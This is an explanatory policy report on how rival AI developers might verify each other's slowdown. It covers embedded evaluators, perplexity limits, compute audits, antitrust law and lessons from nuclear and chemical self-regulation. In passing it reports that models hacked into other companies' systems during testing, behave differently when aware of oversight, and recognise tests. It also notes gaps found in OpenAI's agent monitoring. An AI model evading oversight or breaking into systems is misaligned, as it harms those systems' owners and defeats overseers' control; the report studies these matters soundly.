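Developers can learn that their rivals have slowed down only if someone can observe it. *Verification* is how one party confirms that another is keeping a promise. For restraint in AI, it has to cover several facts at once, because a company could delay a training run as promised while holding a stronger model that nobody outside knows about. It could use that model to speed up research on the next one, or move the work to rented chips.

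| What a rival needs to know | Who could see it in December 2026 | Checks so far only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a training run has started | The company and any evaluators it lets in | Regular audits of how the company uses its chips |
| What its unreleased models can do | The company, its evaluators, and the public if the company publishes scores | A shared measure with agreed limits |
| Whether those models are building their successors | The company and, at Anthropic, METR | A compulsory wait before internal use |
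| How much computing power is in use, and for what | The company and, in part, whoever rents it the chips | Audited logs, and chips that report their location |

### What outsiders could confirm about the six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November to January shows how hard even the first of these facts is to check. The November start date existed only in Anthropic's plans, so a company that had always meant to start in January could have announced the same delay.

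The best public evidence is still the October prospectus, which disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. Anthropic filed it five weeks before Amodei's essay, so he did not invent the delay for the essay, and Anthropic would face legal risk if investors discovered that the disclosure was false. But the filing came too early to show whether Anthropic would keep to the delay. Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's word for three claims that UA.News reported from Amodei's essay: that no incident had prompted the delay, that smaller-scale research would make up only some of the lost time, and that dozens of engineers had moved to safety work.

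Evaluators have already learned the kind of facts that would settle the question. In an 11-week study of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR identified three unreleased models and said when their training runs finished, the last in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR could in principle also publish the start date of the delayed run, although Anthropic regards some training information as commercially sensitive.

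A month later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), charted the company's progress since 2023, including three internal models dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The delay presumably applies to the model after the November one. Anthropic therefore had a large unreleased improvement while it waited, and rivals trying to judge how much it had given up learned this only because Kaplan chose to tell them.

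Anthropic could have made the original date easier to check, without revealing its plans, by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of its training schedule. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If a company publishes the hash in September and shows the schedule to an evaluator in December, the evaluator can confirm that nobody has altered it since. A company could still write a false schedule, but it would have to plan the deception months in advance.

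### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. Under his September pledge, they would check whether Anthropic was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.

In the banking model he cited, the biggest banks understand their own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside them to catch dangerous bets before they hurt the public. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is scale. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, whereas a large bank has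 whole teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades.

METR has six people at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that their access had begun. They have company computers, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains.

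Anthropic's other evaluators get less than METR does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

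OpenAI matched the pledge but has delivered less of it. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any staff it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which the industry has no standards yet.

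Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

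These terms are still better than the ones OpenAI offered in the summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found gaps in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but published only a broad summary and could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

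For a rival, the bigger problem with the November programme is that none of the four assessors has the job of confirming that OpenAI has slowed down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will study whether OpenAI's models are aligned and whether its safeguards work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it will be looking for misbehaviour.

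### What trade secrets hide

The evidence an evaluator most needs is often what a competitor would most want. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November study that Anthropic had arranged separately from the embedded programme. METR disclosed that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

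McCandlish's reason is good, and anyone who wants AI to slow down should probably share it. But it means rivals get METR's verdict and have to decide whether to trust METR. They may have reason to, since METR now works inside both leading companies and each has seen how it operates. METR still cannot compare the two directly, because its staff who evaluate Anthropic work behind an information barrier that excludes even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

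An outside reader of the full evidence can still correct what a company tells the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. In the private version, it was less sure and called a figure above two "plausible." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read both versions and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version was defensible, but a rival relying on it would have thought Anthropic was further from its own threshold than Anthropic itself believed.

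### The dispute over perplexity

A limit on capability requires a measure that several companies can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he published figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

Language models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each token that might come next. *Perplexity* measures how well they do this. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four tokens that actually came next in a text. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.04. Without the minus sign, this is the model's log-perplexity, which researchers also call its *pretraining loss*. Its perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity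 of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and those models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can oversee their models better, for example with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

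Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but he sees three problems with using the measure as a limit. The first is that it misses *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

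| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

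The two scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep pretraining loss and add measures of the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. History also supports both positions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level would have missed most of the progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit would now matter. Researchers can also use loss, unlike Kaplan's additional measures, to forecast how strong a model will be before they finish training it.

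A more basic difficulty is that loss figures are hard to compare across companies. Pachocki's come from OpenAI's internal code, which no rival can use as a test. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that did the mathematics. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but the models would still differ in what they had trained on.

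An evaluator working at several companies could test each one's models on the same secret text and publish only whether each was within the limit. Rivals would then know that the others were holding back, but not exactly how far ahead anyone was, which the race models suggest is riskier to reveal. Pachocki and Kaplan revealed more than that, but each also showed the other's company unreleased models that might otherwise have stayed secret for months. Shortening that delay makes secret racing less rewarding.

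### Following the work and the chips

A company's use of its models to build their successors is harder to express in one number. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development and taking part in more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In METR's study, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. A promise to limit automated research would have to specify which of these measures it used, and only the last is easy to check against released models.

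Computing power is becoming a weaker guide to whether a rival is holding back, although it looks simpler to check because chips are physical objects. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. In December McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. If an advanced chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 of them would need 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations and three days for one a tenth as large. Counting every chip in a data centre would therefore not show whether the company had trained a frontier model there last month.

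An auditor has to know what a company's chips are being used for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities, and publish the totals about every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, capabilities research uses 66 per cent of the computing power at a company that is not pacing and 20 per cent at one that is.

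A company could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand this, but that stronger auditing would keep the error to about 6 per cent. That is accurate enough to distinguish 66 per cent from 20, but much less useful for enforcing the AI Futures Project's suggested rule, which allows 5 per cent for capabilities research. If the error refers to a company's total computing power, a company could more than double its permitted capabilities research without anyone noticing.

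What counts as capabilities work is also open to argument. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety research and product development and to count doubtful cases as capabilities. None of this auditing is in place. Anthropic has published one relevant figure, that 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one week in July, but it calculated the figure itself.

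### What governments can see and share

Governments see much less of each other's AI projects than evaluators see of a company's. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their power supplies, and American export licences record some of the chips that go abroad. But these checks miss smuggled chips, and a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a model. Inspectors would also learn less from counting chips at a known site than they did from counting missiles, because a country can switch a data centre from permitted to forbidden work without moving anything.

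The checks that would help more are still proposals. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills, including a Chip Security bill. The version introduced in 2025 would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would expose smuggling but not reveal what a chip was doing, which controls built into the chips could in principle confirm. Plan A would have the United States and China declare their computing power and open their research to each other, but neither government has agreed to anything like it. They currently have an incident hotline and a dialogue.

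They could still work together on some safety research, such as tests for deception, without helping each other build stronger models. Apollo and OpenAI have published joint work showing that models behave differently when they are aware of oversight. Other developers can learn from it what to look for, but not how to train a better model. Developers can share incident reports in the same way. Anthropic, for example, can warn others that flawed training environments cause misbehaviour and keep the environments themselves secret.

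Other safety findings are harder to separate from capability. Kaplan reported that Anthropic's larger models scored better on an automated test of misalignment, with Fable 5.2 at 2.67 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 at 3.19, where lower is better. He cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the result. If the finding holds up, it is useful for safety but also gives every developer a reason to train larger models. Sharing detailed flaws in a monitoring system is also risky, because an attacker could use them before the owner fixes them.

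Verification tools may be the best place for rival governments to start cooperating, since the tools reveal little about how to build AI and both sides need them before either can rely on a deal. The United States and China would probably have to design them together, because China is unlikely to let an American device record what happens in its data centres unless its own engineers can confirm that the device transmits nothing beyond that record.

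## Whether rivals may agree and whether industry bodies work

Even if developers could check each other's restraint perfectly, competition law might stop them from agreeing to it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as *illegal per se*, which means the companies can't defend the agreement by explaining why they made it. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks a lot like a limit on output.

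Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that slows down on its own does not breach it, even if its rivals then slow down for their own reasons. The company takes a legal risk if it arranges the same slowdown with others.

### Four things rivals might agree on

Developers run little antitrust risk by sharing safety findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that exchanging incident reports would raise serious antitrust concerns. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress exempted such exchanges by statute. The risk is greater when a report also reveals commercial plans. A warning that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment may reveal to a rival when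 that model is due, and exchanging release dates or prices can help companies collude without a formal deal.

Agreeing on a common test also carries fairly little antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing, and to organisations that develop technical standards. Partners that notify the government in advance can also limit what they would owe in a private lawsuit to the plaintiffs' actual loss, instead of the usual three times that loss. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more loosely in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

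A release standard is harder to defend, because it determines what reaches the market. Suppose five developers agree not to release any model that fails a test of whether it helps novices make biological weapons. The Act would probably protect their work on the test. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so it may not protect the promise to withhold a failing model. The developers would face less legal risk if a standards body published the threshold and each company decided for itself whether to follow it.

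Rival developers could not count on a court accepting safety as a justification for their agreement, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more willing to accept a rule aimed at one specific danger, but the first company to rely on that would be taking a legal risk.

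An agreement to pause is the riskiest of the four. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which one model's failure on a dangerous-capability test leads every developer to pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves:

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
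|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with one auditor, which tells all of them to pause | Uncertain |
| Pausing agreement | The developers sign a contract with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Felstead points out that whatever makes a pause credible also proves that the companies agreed to it. Commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for leaving would all be evidence for a plaintiff. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity has the same problem, since developers who signed it would be agreeing not to build a better product until some condition held.

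The companies would have some arguments against the per se rule. Courts have sometimes declined to apply it to arrangements they had little experience with, or to industries such as sports leagues, where rivals must cooperate to offer a product at all. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh those arguments against the prospect of years of litigation.

The race models suggest a way around this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms watches the other and adjusts its speed, without any signed agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a breach of section 1. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings could therefore support joint pacing without an agreement. But if the firms are stuck in a race that both would like to leave, they would need to change each other's expectations, and lawyers would warn them against the conversations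 that could do this most quickly.

### The September lawsuit and the enforcers

Competition law became a practical problem within days of Amodei's September essay. He had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could hold certain safety conversations. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

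The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed, and similar statements are weak evidence of an agreement. The companies also kept releasing stronger models all autumn, which makes it harder to show that anyone was harmed. But even a weak case can discourage other chief executives from publicly endorsing a rival's proposal.

Federal officials have shown little support for an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed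 that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

These people may not disagree with Amodei as much as it seems, because "safety cooperation" can mean either sharing findings or slowing down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement on cyberattacks, which Woodward alluded to, does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates. Companies may therefore need no waiver to talk about safety, as Lehane says, but still need one to discuss limiting their pace, as Amodei says.

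### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", which describes a joint pause even more directly than American law does. But European law lets companies defend any kind of agreement by showing that it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

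A short pause with a clear trigger might meet some of these conditions. The last would be the hardest to meet if every leading developer joined. The developers would also have to explain how a lower risk of catastrophe benefits their customers, when most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.

Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, cites a car industry case as a warning. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers held back technology that would have helped the public, whereas AI developers would hold back technology they thought dangerous. Still, the Commission punished an agreement to limit a technology even though the companies had not fixed prices. It did not object to the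 carmakers' work on common technical standards, so the difference between a shared standard and a shared limit matters in Europe too.

An American waiver would not bind the European Commission. The leading developers sell in both markets, so any pause would have to be lawful in both.

### Guidance, exemption or government direction

New guidance would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market, or for joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. The leading AI developers could hardly have used either, because together they have most of the market, and if all of them paused, no independent effort would remain at the frontier. The agencies opened an inquiry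 into new guidelines in 2026. Felstead would like these to say when a pausing arrangement would be judged under the rule of reason. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and the next administration could reverse the guidance.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it describes a plan and asks whether the department would sue. The department can say that it does not intend to, say that it would, or decline to answer. Even a favourable answer describes only its present intentions. When Felstead surveyed the options in 2025, no frontier developer seemed to have asked, perhaps because developers feared that they would get no answer and draw attention to themselves. Woodward's offer makes that fear less convincing, and a leader could submit a draft pacing agreement without waiting for anyone else.

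Congress could grant an exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Felstead proposes a narrower exemption, an amendment to the research act that would allow pauses with specific safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about frontier risks, while letting the government seek an injunction against abuses. The bill would settle the first of the four cases, but it is unclear whether it would settle the last. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and would rather give safety talks a proper structure without an exemption.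 They suspect that incumbents want protection from competitors, a suspicion critics also raise about new regulation.

Government direction would protect the companies best, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would not necessarily require a new statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But the president would have to want the agreement, and in September President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown.

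### What the existing bodies have done

American developers already belong to several voluntary arrangements. None has a formal penalty for a company that falls short.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of 2025 | Share information and fund safety research |
| CAISI testing agreements | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Submit models to government tests |
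| August 2026 review framework | Developers of closed models that choose to join | Submit a model up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up controls, audits and board oversight |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an agreement on sharing information in March 2025. The agreement is hard to judge because the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, but incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 provide a rough test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all members, disclosed within a few weeks of each other that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. Nolan reports that Irregular, the contractor involved in Meta's incident, described it as the same type of configuration error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Members share information partly to avoid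 repeating each other's mistakes, but Meta's incident may have happened before Anthropic noticed its own, so the Forum may have had no chance to prevent it.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a better record. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. It had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that specialists from across the government can look for national security risks. Few outsiders could carry out such a serious test.

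CAISI is politically weak, however, because Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis. One director lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A company may learn a lot from an unpublished assessment of its own model, but its rivals can't use that assessment to decide whether they can safely slow down.

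The federal review framework of August 2026 has a worse version of this problem because its rules are secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. President Trump's order of 2 June, which created the framework, states that it is not a licensing requirement. By Nolan's account, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

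During the review, the company would reportedly keep the model in a secure environment and limit employees' access to it. If that stops the company's own researchers from using the model, a 30-day review would also delay its use in building its successor by 30 days, about twice as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework works this way. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes a post by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that called the secrecy "baffling".

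### The White House Accord

The White House did publish the Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed on 29 September. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduce most of the text. It describes what every company that trains and deploys frontier models should do, but only the signatories promise to do it. Each of them undertakes to:

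- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that they do not hack into systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports

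The signatories also agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later. They do not promise to slow down, observe a common limit or share their audits with each other. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

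President Trump called the pact "morally binding". Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* recounts that Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The companies had made little visible progress by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, which is an improvement on the original text.

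The Accord may be a little easier to enforce than it looks. The FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, and it might have an easy case against a signatory that advertised an independent audit it never had. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But such a suit could only hold a company to what it had promised, and each signatory chooses its own auditor.

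### What happened in nuclear power and chemicals

Other dangerous industries have tried policing themselves, with mixed results. The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another accident at any one plant could close every plant.

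About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Plants with poor grades also came to pay more for insurance.

These pressures did not always work without the government. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's two top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO gave the board a harsh account of the company's management.

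American reactors did become more reliable. A typical reactor had around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and one or two a year by the early 1990s. How much INPO contributed is uncertain, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and there were no utilities outside INPO to compare with.

The chemical industry is a better comparison, because many firms stayed out of its programme. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American trade association started Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but faced no explicit penalty for ignoring them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that facilities had to report by law, adjusted for each facility's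 size and line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that firms can join such a programme for its reputation and leave the work to others.

Members might have been firms that would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and still found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. But their companion study found that it reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the member's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI is similar, an industry body could be quite good at preventing escapes and hacks that embarrass a company, but bad at restraining a race whose risks fall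 on everyone.

### How far the conditions hold for AI

An example with illustrative numbers shows why a shared reputation was not enough for the chemical industry. Suppose five companies each expect to lose a year's profit if any of them causes a disaster. The yearly chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if none follows a safety standard and 2 per cent if all do, and each company contributes equally to the reduction. Following the standard costs each company 2 per cent of its yearly profit. If all comply, each bears a total expected cost of 4 per cent of profit, compared with 5 per cent if none does. But a company that quietly stops complying saves 2 per cent and adds only 0.6 per cent to its own expected loss. It will comply only if cheating costs it at least another 1.4 per cent of profit, for example through higher insurance premiums or lost customers.

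AI developers share a reputation to some extent. The summer's incidents at three companies alarmed people about the whole industry, but in June the White House switched off only Anthropic's models. AI developers also compete for the same customers, and a company can profit from looking safer than its rivals. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, mostly served separate regions, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers and had little to gain from a neighbour's disgrace.

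There are almost no sanctions. None of the voluntary bodies has a formal way to penalise a member, and no evaluator grades all the developers on one scale. The Accord's signatories could change this by hiring a common auditor and sharing the grades with each other's boards. That would be fairly safe under competition law, as long as the grades covered safety controls and revealed nothing about release plans.

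The government has some power in reserve, since the White House has shown that it can take a model off the market within days. But INPO's members knew roughly what the nuclear regulator expected, so they could avoid a shutdown by meeting its standards. An AI company can't do this reliably when the review framework is secret and the government acts on disputed grounds. The administration has also praised "self-policing", which makes action against a careless signatory seem less likely.

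The largest firm's incentives depend on what the body requires. A utility with many reactors had the most to lose from another utility's accident, so it gained by keeping INPO strong. A leading AI developer gains from standards it already meets, because its rivals have to catch up. Anthropic, for instance, already hosts outside evaluators, so the Accord's audits add little to its burden. But a limit on pace hurts the leader, especially when its lead is most valuable. In the example above, a pause that cost each company 20 per cent of its profit would not be worth joining even if it eliminated the whole 5 per cent risk. A leader would have to think a disaster far more likely, or far more damaging to itself, to see a benefit in staying in a body that slowed it down.

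## Whether dominant states have kept themselves bound

Powerful states have sometimes accepted limits on themselves. They have even less reason to do so than a leading company has to stay in an industry body that slows it down, because no government above them can make them stay. Political scientists disagree about why these states accepted limits, and their explanations imply different advice about when a leader should.

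### Three accounts of when to accept limits

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the winner of a great war can benefit from limiting its own power. It can impose its will almost everywhere, but doing so drains its resources, and its advantage will fade. Weaker states, meanwhile, fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry argues that the two sides can strike a bargain in which the leader works through institutions that limit how it uses its power, and weaker states accept its leadership instead of resisting it. If the institutions last, the leader will still live under rules it likes after its advantage has gone. Ikenberry compares the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds that such binding went furthest after 1945, when the United States tied itself to its allies through bodies such as NATO.

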